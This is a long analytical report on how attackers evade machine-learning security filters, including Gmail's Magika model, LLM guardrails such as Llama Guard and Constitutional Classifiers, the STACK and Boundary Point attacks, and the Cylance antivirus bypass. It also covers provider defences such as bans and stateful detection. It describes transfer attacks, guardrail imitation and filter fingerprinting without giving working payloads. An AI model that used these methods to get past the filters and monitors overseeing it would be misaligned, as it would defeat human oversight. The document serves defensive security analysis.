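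They also note that attacks prepared on entirely unrelated models might still transfer, and that an attacker could get around the defence with a very large number of live queries or with access to both the private weights and the key. The researchers tested whether probing the live system would reveal the secret positions used in the earlier repair, but they describe no similar test for the key.

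That gap is important because researchers have tried secret keys before. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed scrambling images with a key before a model classifies them, and its experiments included attackers who tried to estimate the key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) noted that a recent study had found defences of this kind still vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. Gmail's version works on files rather than images and may hold up better, but it may not work for other defensive models. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the scrambling does so little damage because file types differ greatly from one another. They don't know whether it would work on harder tasks with subtler patterns, which probably include detecting malicious prompts.

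The key protects Gmail because Gmail no longer runs the model that Google gives away. Other users of Magika remain exposed, as Gmail was before the repair. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) reports that Magika has been integrated into VirusTotal, the malware-sharing site abuse.ch, and Apache Tika, a free program for processing documents. By November 2025, people were downloading Magika more than a million times a month. An attacker who rehearses on the current download has an exact copy of the model at every organisation that runs it unchanged.

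Those organisations could add their own key, but then they would have to train their own model. Google's training data is proprietary, and Nasr and colleagues could only offer help with collecting similar files. They also said they were releasing the code for the defence alongside Magika. In July 2026, Google still described Magika on the project's front page as routing Gmail's files, but did not mention the attack or the defence there. The code may be elsewhere in the project. A small company that installs Magika from that page might never learn that Gmail uses a different version.

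Later work on Magika has focused on accuracy. Google announced version 1.0 a month after the study came out, with support for more than 200 file types, and did not mention resistance to attacks. Nasr and colleagues say newer versions differ only slightly in design, so the same weakness probably remains. However, there seems to be no published attack on version 1.0 or on Gmail's keyed model.

*MimeLens* (Bommarito, 2026) tested Magika 1.1 on ordinary files. Magika gave the expected type for 72% of them, compared with 83% for Bommarito's own model. The expected types came from libmagic, an older rule-based detector that his model had learned to imitate, so, as Bommarito acknowledges, the result partly measures agreement with libmagic. Magika matched libmagic on every GIF image and PHP script but on only 57% of files in the older Excel format. If many of those disagreements are real mistakes,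 some malicious spreadsheets could reach the wrong scanner without the attacker having to search for changes that fool Magika.

The study is also weaker evidence for the benefits of openness than it may appear. Nasr and colleagues hope it will encourage others to publish security tools, since it led to a fix. But the people who found the flaw worked for Google, got the test files from Magika's developers and had the Gmail team's permission, so they could have done the same work on a model Google had never published. Outsiders could have found the flaw in the public copy, but testing it on Gmail with real malware would have been legally risky without Google's permission.

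### Whether criminals had done this

The study cannot show whether anyone had attacked Gmail this way. The researchers report no criminal use, and their experiments involved only test files and their own accounts. Google has no record of searches attackers run offline, and a malicious attachment that got through would look like ordinary mail unless another check caught it or a victim reported it. Magika's weights had been public for about 20 months when the study appeared in October 2025. Gmail may have run the published version for most of that time, but the researchers don't give the date of the repair.

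Criminals have cheaper options, such as ready-made kits for attacks through documents. *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, an undated set of slides from a Google researcher, describes kits that include antivirus evasion and sell for $400 to $5,000. The slides suggest that Gmail's ban on executable files pushes attackers towards documents. *The Video That Plays You* (Lake, 2026) describes a kit that hides malware in a fake video file that can pass file-type checks. Criminals clearly try to fool file-type detectors, but neither source gives any sign that they have searched a model's weights to do it.

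Nasr and colleagues accept that few real attackers have used such a search against a working system, usually because something easier was available. They argue that Gmail was an exception, because fooling Magika took a standard method and a free download, while disguising malware from a specialised scanner is laborious. They did not publish their own search software, to keep it out of real malware campaigns, and offered it only to universities on request.

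## Attacks prepared on a stand-in model

Files that Nasr and colleagues prepared on stand-in models fooled Google's private file-type model 20% of the time, even with a secret key protecting it. Their simulated attackers knew the model's design and how Google had trained it. Attackers usually know less about a defensive model they can't download, but that model may also lack a secret key. The remaining protection depends on which stand-in attackers can get and how often inputs that evade it also evade the target.

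### Three ways to get a stand-in

The easiest stand-in is an open model related to the target. Developers often make a filter by training an existing open model further, as with two filters in the Aegis series that are based on Meta's Llama Guard. If a company retrains Llama Guard on its own data and hosts the result, an attacker can still download the original.

Attackers can also train their own model on data like the target's, as the Gmail researchers did. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, notes that attackers who do this rely partly on luck.

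The remaining option is to train a model to imitate the target's answers. A closer imitation makes inputs that evade it more likely to evade the target too, so the attacker can improve the odds with more effort. But the provider can log every query the attacker sends to collect those answers.

### Why evading inputs transfer

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that images altered to fool one neural network often fool others. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), this happened even when the networks had learned from different data. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues later found that such images also fool networks with other designs and classifiers that use other machine-learning methods. In 2016, Papernot's group trained a stand-in model to mimic a target's answers, which turned this effect into a way of attacking models whose weights the attacker had never seen.

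Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, compared the boundaries at which different models switch from one answer to another. They found that these boundaries lie close together, and that the altered inputs that fool one model overlap substantially with those that fool another. They also constructed cases in which no transfer occurs, so transfer is common but not guaranteed.

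One explanation for why attacks transfer between models is that the models learn the same unreliable patterns from the same data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes the causes of transfer as unknown, but cites a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues that attributes models' vulnerability to the dataset. Some features help a model get the right answer on its training data but stop working when the input changes slightly. Suppose the harmful documents in a widely used collection rarely contain a company logo. Two filters trained on that collection may both learn to treat a logo as a sign that a document is harmless, even if their designs have nothing in common. An attacker who discovers this on one filter can then use it against the other.

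*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the two factors that NIST cites, the target's vulnerability and the stand-in's complexity. A target that is easy to fool directly is therefore also easier to fool through a stand-in.

Early studies also found that an attack prepared on one model can much more easily make a second model err than make it give the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. For example, a picture of a cat altered to be labeled a dog may get a different wrong label from the second model. This doesn't protect a filter that only passes or blocks inputs, because the only mistake it can make on a harmful input is to pass it.

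### Predicting transfer from similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He tested whether the same jailbreaks work on similar language models. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and compared all 380 ordered pairs.

To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and looked at how it represented them internally. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If *G* and *G'* are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs for two models, their similarity is

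*m* = |*G* ∩ *G'*| / |*G* ∪ *G'*|

which is the number of pairs that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. It's 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Values above 0.5 were rare.

When two models were highly similar, a jailbreak that worked strongly on one was always a good guide to what would work on the other. Some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, so low similarity doesn't guarantee safety. The link between similarity and shared weaknesses was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

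The researchers then made three pairs of models from different families more similar by training one model in each pair on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. For one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks prepared on the imitation then transferred better to the original. Training a model to imitate a larger one from its own family had almost no effect on their similarity, probably because they already had so much in common.

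This weakens defenses that rely on spotting harmful queries, because the imitation used none. But the method may work less well on a filter. A general-purpose model's paragraph-long reply to a harmless request reveals a lot about the model, while a filter that gives only a verdict returns "pass" for nearly all such requests. To learn where such a filter draws the line, an imitator has to submit inputs it blocks, which the provider can see. A filter that returns a score reveals more, even on harmless inputs.

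### When transfer fails

Attacks transfer between language models less reliably than early results suggested. In 2023, researchers presented strings of text that jailbroke several open models and also worked on hosted ones, including GPT-4. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such strings transferred inconsistently when tested on more models. They did particularly badly on open models trained for safety with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons of better and worse answers.

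Jailbreak images transfer even less well. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models that accept images and text, and the researchers got partial transfer only between models that had started from the same weights. They also doubted that preparing an image on several models at once would be enough to make it transfer, although this method worked well against Gmail's file-type model.

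*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation for why text attacks transfer between models more readily than image attacks. All language models receive text in much the same form, but each model that accepts images converts them into its own internal representation, so an attack designed for one representation has little effect on another. In the paper's tests on 16 models that accept images, text attacks prepared on two could transfer to the other 14, and there was some sign that transfer was stronger between models that shared a language component.

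The same thing seems to happen with filters that check images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), altered images misled the filter they were made for 76% to 86% of the time, but other filters only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to the different components the filters use to process images. The images were harmless ones altered to look unsafe, and the imagined attacker was a competitor who wanted its own filter to keep working. Since the researchers had no reason to make the images fool other filters, the figures probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

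Attacks also tend to transfer better from robust models to weaker ones than the other way round. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition whose organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the competing models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, also worked on most of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same asymmetry in an earlier competition, and finds that models from the same developer share weaknesses.

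This matters because an attacker's stand-in is usually an open model, and open models were generally among the easier ones to beat. An attacker who stops at the first attack that fools a weak stand-in will learn little about a strong target. However, the competitors attacked Qwen3 VL by sending it messages, as they did every other model, without using its weights. An attacker with the weights could look for stronger attacks, which Angell and colleagues found more likely to transfer.

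Jailbreaks transfer more easily from large models to small ones, which defenders might be able to use. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) studies using small models to check prompts before they reach a large one. It gives an example of a jailbreak prepared on a model with 70 billion parameters that also worked on one with 125 million.

### A complete set of filters, attacked with and without direct access

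*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested a language model protected by two filters, one checking the user's request and the other checking the reply. It measured how often attackers could get useful answers to extremely harmful requests. Existing attacks never succeeded against the best pair of filters it tested.

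An attacker who could query the system directly and see which part had blocked a request succeeded 71% of the time. An attacker who prepared on a stand-in succeeded 33% of the time, about half as often. The stand-in was not a close match for the target, since its filters used a different company's model (Qwen3 instead of Gemma 2) and much simpler instructions.

Preparing the attack on the stand-in took 15 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, compared with 507 hours for the direct attack. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is $45 against about $1,500. The difference in how visible the attacks are to the provider is larger. Based on the settings that McKenzie and colleagues report, the direct attack sent more than 300,000 queries in the search against the first filter alone. The prepared attack needed at most 40 live queries for each harmful request, and counted as a success if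 any of them worked. If an attacker sent all 40, a provider that noticed one failed query in 100 would miss them about two-thirds of the time, but one that noticed one in ten would almost always catch them.

The researchers got the 33% result by testing attacks on the target's individual filters and choosing the best ones. This saved time, but a real attacker might not be able to do it. They think testing on the whole system would also work, but it would take more live queries. The attack would fail against a filter that checks the reply as the model writes it, because that filter would check the harmful text before the part designed to fool it.

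Hosted commercial filters may also be built on public models. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) notes that prompt filters, including the one in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, commonly use retrained versions of BERT, a language model that anyone can download. An attacker could build a stand-in from BERT too, but inputs that evade the stand-in wouldn't necessarily evade the hosted filter.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers avoid publishing their filters or close relatives of them, and train on private data or start from a model that isn't public. These measures would make the available stand-ins less similar to the target, which fits the results of Angell and colleagues. Few small defenders, though, could train a filter without starting from a public model.

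### Imitating a hosted filter

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, tried to copy the filtering behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 by training an open model with 8 billion parameters on the three systems' responses. They spent less than $85 on queries and report that the copies matched the originals' rules more than 92% of the time.

The 92% agreement comes from a multiple-choice test on ethical values, so it doesn't show that the copy lets through the same harmful prompts as ChatGPT. On jailbreak prompts, the copy was much more permissive. Llama Guard gave the copy's replies an average toxicity score of 0.201, compared with 0.025 for ChatGPT's. On prompt injections the scores were closer, at 0.219 for the copy and 0.164 for ChatGPT. The experiments also copied each system as a whole, so the results don't distinguish a filter's decisions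 from the language model's own refusals.

The researchers didn't test whether inputs designed to evade the copies also evade the originals. Their "transferability" tests check whether a copy trained on jailbreaks also recognises prompt injections, and vice versa. The study makes it plausible that attackers can build a useful stand-in cheaply, but it doesn't show how well attacks prepared on the stand-in would work on the original.

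The imitation was also detectable. Yao and colleagues drew on 3,600 jailbreak prompts and 4,200 prompt injections for training, and they suggest that providers check their logs for such patterns. An imitator who asks only harmless questions, as Angell and colleagues did, would be harder to spot.

### Finding out which filter a service uses

An attacker can find out which filter a service uses even if the organisation hasn't announced it. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed probes for four open filters, WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard. A service tends to refuse probes designed for its own filter and answer those designed for others. The researchers tested the probes on chatbots built on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, some with no filter and others with one of ten filters, and identified the four filters correctly every time. Adding a second filter didn't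 hide the first in any of the 36 combinations they tested.

Retraining an open filter may not hide its origin. The probes for the original Llama Guard also matched two Aegis filters made from it, with scores of 1.00 and 0.81, where anything above 0.5 counts as a match. An attacker wouldn't get an exact copy of Aegis from this result alone, but would know which related model to download.

Yang and colleagues got these results on chatbots they built themselves. They didn't test handwritten rules or filters available only through an API, and they describe a fully proprietary filter as a harder problem. The attacker also needs separate probes for each candidate filter, and each successful probe triggers a refusal that the operator can log.

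A private configuration can be hard to hide, at least for general-purpose models. *FLIPS* (2026) describes how regulators could recognise a particular deployment, meaning a model together with its settings. With 32 queries, the method picked the right deployment 77% of the time from 237 built on only 25 models. It assumes that the provider doesn't try to interfere, and it works on models that write text, which reveal more than a filter that only passes or blocks.

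The assumption that attackers can learn which model a defender runs therefore holds well for popular open filters, but much less well for filters that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Thresholds, instructions and extra layers

Operators who run the same filter can set it up differently, which could stop one evading input from working against all of them, but many may keep the default settings. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) gives 0.5 as the default threshold for four widely used open filters, including both sizes of Prompt Guard 2.

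Varying the threshold would help only a little, because an attacker with the weights can see the score and keep improving an input until it scores below any threshold operators are likely to choose. Even when McKenzie and colleagues set their thresholds so strictly that the filters blocked 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractical for most uses, the prepared attack still succeeded a third of the time.

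Secret instructions alone don't seem to be enough to stop these attacks. In the same study, the attack transferred even though the target's filters had long instructions with worked examples, which the stand-in's filters lacked. The underlying model also differed, so the study can't isolate how much protection the instructions added.

Extra layers help more, particularly when the attacker can't tell which one blocked a request. The direct attack needed this information because it worked on one filter at a time. McKenzie and colleagues found that the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed it and that attackers could infer it for GPT-5. They recommend making all refusals look alike. This wouldn't stop an attack prepared on a stand-in model, but it would remove the easier, direct route to a 71% success rate.

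### From small filters to large reasoning models

Much of the evidence on stand-ins comes from small models, and some of it won't apply to large ones. An attacker can train hundreds of copies of a 1 MB file-type model, as the Gmail researchers did, but almost nobody could train hundreds of large language models from scratch. Attackers of large models depend on open releases and imitation instead. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that size alone won't protect the target, since similarity predicted transfer better among the larger models they tested.

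Large models also answer less predictably. A small classifier normally gives the same file the same score every time, so an input that fools an exact copy will also fool the original. In the agent competition, attacks that had succeeded often failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. Reruns succeeded at least 50% of the time for the Claude and GPT families, so rehearsing on an exact copy of a language model would still be useful, but the attacker would have to plan for failures.

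Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, may add some resistance. When the organisers tested Kimi K2, the transferred attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without, a small difference on a single model. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports that two attack methods developed on open reasoning models also worked on three hosted ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers ran the methods against the hosted models through their APIs, so only the general approach carried over, and an attacker could learn that from a published paper without downloading any model.

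These tests measured whether large models refuse harmful requests or resist hijacking while doing another task. A reasoning model that works only as a filter, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, has a narrower job and may respond differently. Its weights are public, so an attacker can practice on the model itself and needs a stand-in only for the customer's written policy.

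## Closed products that run on the attacker's own machine

An attacker who can't download a filter's weights may not need a stand-in model, because many filters come inside closed products, such as antivirus programs, that run on the attacker's own machine. The attacker can disconnect the machine from the internet and test harmful files on the installed copy without the vendor seeing the results.

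Some vendors score files on their own servers as well as on the customer's machine. A disconnected copy of the product can't reach those servers, so a file that evades it in rehearsal could still be detected on a connected customer's machine.

### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry, used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber published a bypass they had found by analysing the product's engine and model. They wanted to test "pure AI" products, which depend on a model for most of their detection. Ashkenazy explains in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that they chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but it was harder to obtain.

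The researchers found that the model gave too much weight to a type of feature that an attacker can easily change. By exploiting this, they got all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019 past the model, along with close to 90% of a larger set of 384. The analysis, the bypass and the blog post took them about a week in total.

The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports a success rate of about 85% for the bypass, while Cylance's internal testing found 50%. The warning gives no reason for the gap but describes the attacker's effort as low at either rate. It notes that unsophisticated attackers could use the flaw on any malicious program they had, without rewriting it. At 50%, an attacker with several programs to choose from would need to try two on average, if the results were independent.

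BlackBerry accepted that the flaw was real but rejected Skylight's description of it as a "universal bypass". BlackBerry (2019) said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company's longer reply lists the product's other defences, including memory protection and script controls.

Skylight and BlackBerry were mostly talking about different things. Skylight measured how often the model passed a malicious file, and its method worked on nearly every file it tried. BlackBerry was describing the whole product, which might still have stopped the malware once it started to run. Neither SearchSecurity's report nor BlackBerry's reply gives a figure for how often it did. NIST lists the attack as universal, which fits Skylight's results but not necessarily the product as a whole.

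### Repairing the installed copies

Skylight published its findings on 18 July. By 21 July, BlackBerry had fixed its cloud-based scoring and promised new software for installed copies "in the next few days". It had added tampering checks to the part of the product that reads files, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

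According to the CERT Coordination Center, installed copies that had connected to Cylance's services since 21 July should have received the patch automatically. A customer who kept the product offline would have missed it. BlackBerry had also promised its first hotfix only to customers on current versions.

The repair began quickly because Skylight had announced the flaw publicly. The researchers hadn't warned BlackBerry beforehand because they didn't consider the flaw a software vulnerability. A criminal who found the same flaw could have used it secretly, leaving BlackBerry to discover the problem from successful infections.

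It's less clear how much the repair achieved. Ashkenazy had predicted that a quick fix would be easy to defeat, and that removing the underlying bias would require the company to choose different features, retrain the model and test it thoroughly. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's method and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It based this on neural networks that researchers had fooled in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder. In September 2019, BlackBerry said it had asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to check the repaired product.

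The CERT Coordination Center also warned that Skylight's way of recovering a model's features would probably work on other security products that use machine learning. Ashkenazy suspected the same of two competitors, Deep Instinct and Endgame, although he expected each to need a different bypass. Neither CERT nor Ashkenazy had tested this. The success rates come from a single model in 2019, so they're a poor guide to how current products would perform.

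### Services that sell rehearsal

Criminals who don't want to install and analyse antivirus products themselves can pay a counter-antivirus service, which scans their file with many products on its own machines and reports which ones detected it. The file never reaches the companies that make the products.

Customers pay counter-antivirus services for secrecy. VirusTotal keeps every file it scans, so malware a criminal uploads there is no longer secret. heise online's *Operation Endgame* describes AVCheck, a counter-antivirus service, as a dark counterpart to VirusTotal whose customers could count on discretion.

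AVCheck was one of the largest such services in the world, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*. The police call a good service of this kind essential for malware attacks. On 27 May 2025, US authorities, working with the Dutch and Finnish police, seized AVCheck's domain, three related domains and the server behind them. The related sites sold "crypting", which disguises malware so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. A criminal could disguise a file, test it, and try again if too many products still caught it.

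The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that undercover investigators bought services from the seized sites and confirmed that their purpose was cybercrime. Court documents link email addresses from the investigation to known ransomware groups. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* adds that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade. The FBI linked one crypting site to the Ryuk ransomware group and to at least 37 other investigations in 29 of its field offices. Crypting services cost between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many tests the customer wants.

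An attacker can therefore rehearse on closed products for less than the price of a laptop. This partly answers a question left open by the phishing study that NIST describes, in which attackers used simple tricks instead of systematic optimisation. Many criminals do rehearse, but by trial and error, which requires only a verdict from each product. The police statements don't separate AI models from the other parts of an antivirus engine, such as lists of known malware, so they don't show how often these customers were trying to fool a model.

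### What the AVCheck seizure changed

Rehearsing through a service can expose criminals, because the service holds information about its users. Police seized AVCheck's server and user database, according to SecurityWeek's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement*. The Dutch police had also put up a fake login page to confront and warn its users. In January 2026, Dutch authorities arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol Airport on suspicion of running the service, as reported in Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). He had reportedly left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure, according to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*.

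eSentire, which sells security monitoring, saw criminals quickly switch to other sites after the seizure and listed five in use. One had advertised on a hacking forum on 14 May 2025, about two weeks before AVCheck closed, and promised not to distribute customers' files to antivirus companies.

A similar service, Scan4You, went offline in May 2017 after the two main suspects were arrested in Latvia, and the court case against its operators ended a year later. Trend Micro, an antivirus company, had been studying Scan4You since 2012 and had passed some of its findings to the FBI. The sites that police closed in 2025 were already in business when Scan4You shut down, so its customers could switch to them.

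One seller of crypting software advertised a test from one of the remaining services in which only one of 40 antivirus engines detected the disguised file. Sellers naturally advertise their best results. The test also only scanned the file, and malware faces further defenses once it runs.

AV-Comparatives (2025), an independent testing laboratory, says it can't reliably make one malware sample that gets past every product in its tests and then contacts its operator. With enough time, it might get past several products, but it would need different samples for different products. This is the judgement of experienced testers explaining their test design, and they give no success rate. If they're right, differences between closed products limit how many organisations an attacker can reach with one rehearsal, but all customers of the same product are still exposed to the same file.

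### Keeping criminals from buying the product

Vendors of expensive business products can try to refuse suspicious customers. In 2022, a researcher leaked years of internal chats from Conti, a ransomware gang. Jones' *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers*, published by Sophos, reports that the chats show Conti tried and failed to buy licences for a Sophos product to test the gang's latest malware. Conti also had trouble buying Carbon Black, a VMware security product. Varonis' *ContiLeaks* reports that the gang apparently offered a third-party business $30,000 to make the purchase.

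The refusals raised Conti's costs, but a large gang could afford them. The Center for Internet Security's *The Conti Leaks* reports that the gang budgeted several thousand dollars a month for its testers' security and antivirus software. For a criminal working alone, $30,000 would be a much bigger obstacle, unless they could rent the product.

Attackers can often rehearse against closed products that run on their own machines. *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked* (Uren, 2025) describes a report by the security company SentinelOne on an underground market for access to business security products. Sellers advertise access openly on cybercrime forums, and buyers can rent it for a limited time. Some sellers run test machines behind a firewall, so that when the product detects malware, it can't send the file to its maker for analysis. SentinelOne has an interest in drawing attention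 to threats against its products, but its account fits with what police found at AVCheck.

The firewall matters because many of these products report to a central console, which can expose criminals who forget to block the connection. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas, Cruz and Dinh, 2025) describes an extortion case that a Palo Alto Networks team investigated. The criminals had broken into a company that used Cortex XDR, Palo Alto's own security product. They installed an older version of it on at least one of their own machines to test a tool for disabling such products. The test machines remained connected to the victim's Cortex system, which gave the investigators access to them.

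The investigators found copies of the tool, videos demonstrating it on several products, and personal files. They used these to identify, with moderate confidence, one of the people behind the tool's sale on criminal forums, but couldn't establish whether this person had carried out the attack. The tool was meant to disable a security product rather than fool a model, but the same reporting link would expose someone testing inputs meant to evade a model. If the criminals had disconnected the machines, the investigators wouldn't have seen any of this.

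### What open weights add

An attacker who runs a disconnected copy of a closed product can search unobserved, just as with an open-weight model. In both cases *d*, the chance that the defender notices a failed try, is zero.

Open weights mainly make the search quicker and easier. A closed product may return only "blocked" or "allowed", which doesn't show how close an input came to passing. An attacker with the weights can also save time by running the model without the rest of the product. A laptop could run 100,000 versions of a file through Magika in under two minutes, while an installed product checking one file a second would take about 28 hours. An attacker who sees only the product's verdicts would probably also need more versions. The delay is still bearable for anyone who expects to use the result against many organisations.

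The larger difference may be the skill required. Ashkenazy and Zini are professional researchers, and they had to work out how Cylance's product read files before they could exploit it. Open weights come with documentation and software for running them, so a less skilled attacker can start immediately. Automation is also reducing this difference. Mott, in *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, and Windows Central report that a researcher at the security firm Outflank spent about three months and $1,500 to $1,600 training an open-weight model to produce malware that evaded Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a closed product. They put the model's success rate at about 8%.

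Open weights also remove the risks of obtaining a copy. Attackers can download the model for free, without a vendor who might refuse to sell to them or a rental service whose customer list police could seize. The model itself doesn't send data to its publisher, so an attacker who forgets to disconnect the machine doesn't reveal their tests to it.

How much publishing a model's weights helps attackers therefore depends on how the developer would otherwise supply the model. Publishing a filter that customers would have installed as closed software saves attackers time, money and some risk, and publishing a model that would have run only on the developer's servers also lets them fail without being observed.

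Gmail's secret key protects its file-type model because both stay on Google's servers. If Google put the keyed model into installable software, an attacker could test files against it without extracting the key, because the software would apply the key to each one.

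## Hosted models: query limits, monitoring and speed of repair

A provider that runs a filter on its own servers can choose its customers, limit and record their queries, and replace the model for everyone at once. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all these controls. How well they protect a hosted filter depends on how much time, effort and money they add to an attack.

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack on two hosted filters, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the filter that checks requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers could see only whether each filter had blocked a query. Getting past Anthropic's filter took about 660,000 queries and $330, and getting past OpenAI's took about 800,000 queries and $210. Human attackers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's filter and fully succeeded only once.

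The price of the queries does not include most of the effort behind the attack. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The accounts in the OpenAI test were also exempt from bans. AISI expects OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary accounts for repeatedly triggering the filter.

### Query limits and bans

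One account limited to 50 queries a day, as in the earlier mail-filter example, would need 36 years to send 660,000 queries. An attacker with 440 accounts could send them in a month.

Accounts can be cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that passing the text-message check many websites require of new users cost an average of $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. SIM costs and photo-ID rules push up the price in Japan.

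The table shows how much accounts would add to the $330 under three invented rules, if the filter blocked half of the attacker's queries.

| Provider's rule | Accounts needed | At UK price | At US price | At Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 queries a day, no bans, search finished in 30 days | 440 | $44 | $114 | $2,200 |
| Ban after seven blocked queries | 47,000 | $4,700 | $12,300 | $232,000 |
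| Ban after one blocked query | 330,000 | $33,000 | $86,000 | $1.6 million |

Bans raise an attacker's costs far more than the daily limit does. But banning customers after one blocked query would also shut out honest ones whenever the filter made a mistake. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a search can avoid many of the queries that a filter flags, so attackers can also reduce the number of bans.

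The Cambridge prices are for social and commercial platforms, and an AI provider may also ask for a payment method. Some purchased verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time.

Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, or roughly 670 per account. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. They wanted to copy a general-purpose model, but attackers searching for inputs that evade a filter could use the same kind of network.

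### Checking who the customers are

Stricter identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require business or identity verification before customers can use certain models. In April 2025, Singh reported in Business Standard that an organisation would need a government-issued ID to verify itself, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under that rule, an attacker would need 47,000 IDs to get 47,000 accounts in a month.

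OpenAI has a stricter programme for access to its more sensitive cybersecurity capabilities. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check and know-your-customer screening. Individual members also need a paid plan and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. The key makes it harder for an attacker to take over an approved member's account.

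Providers often relax their checks for customers they want to help, and attackers exploit this. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and has tightened verification for them. Many small defenders probably use the same routes.

Identity checks also cover only the provider's direct customers. If someone tests the filter through a shop's chatbot, the provider may see only the shop's account.

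### Withholding the score

An attacker who can see a filter's score learns from each query whether the last change helped. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, note that a provider can easily weaken attacks that use the scores by reporting them with fewer digits or adding noise. An attacker who sees only the verdict has to send many very similar queries, often up to tens of thousands.

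AISI's attack used only verdicts and still cost just a few hundred dollars in queries, so withholding scores does little by itself. It mainly helps by making the attacker send more queries, which gives the provider more to detect. But honest customers need the scores to choose their own thresholds.

### Recognising a series of similar queries

Someone trying to get a malicious document past a filter will usually submit many slightly different versions of it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed catching attackers by looking for these series of similar queries instead of judging each query on its own. The provider stores past queries and measures how closely each new one resembles them. If the resemblance exceeds a set limit, the provider rejects the query or bans the account.

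In early results, a detector called Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) describes another detector, which protects a malware classifier for industrial equipment by comparing each query with earlier ones from the same account. But *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that attackers who know about the similarity limit can adjust their queries to stay below it.

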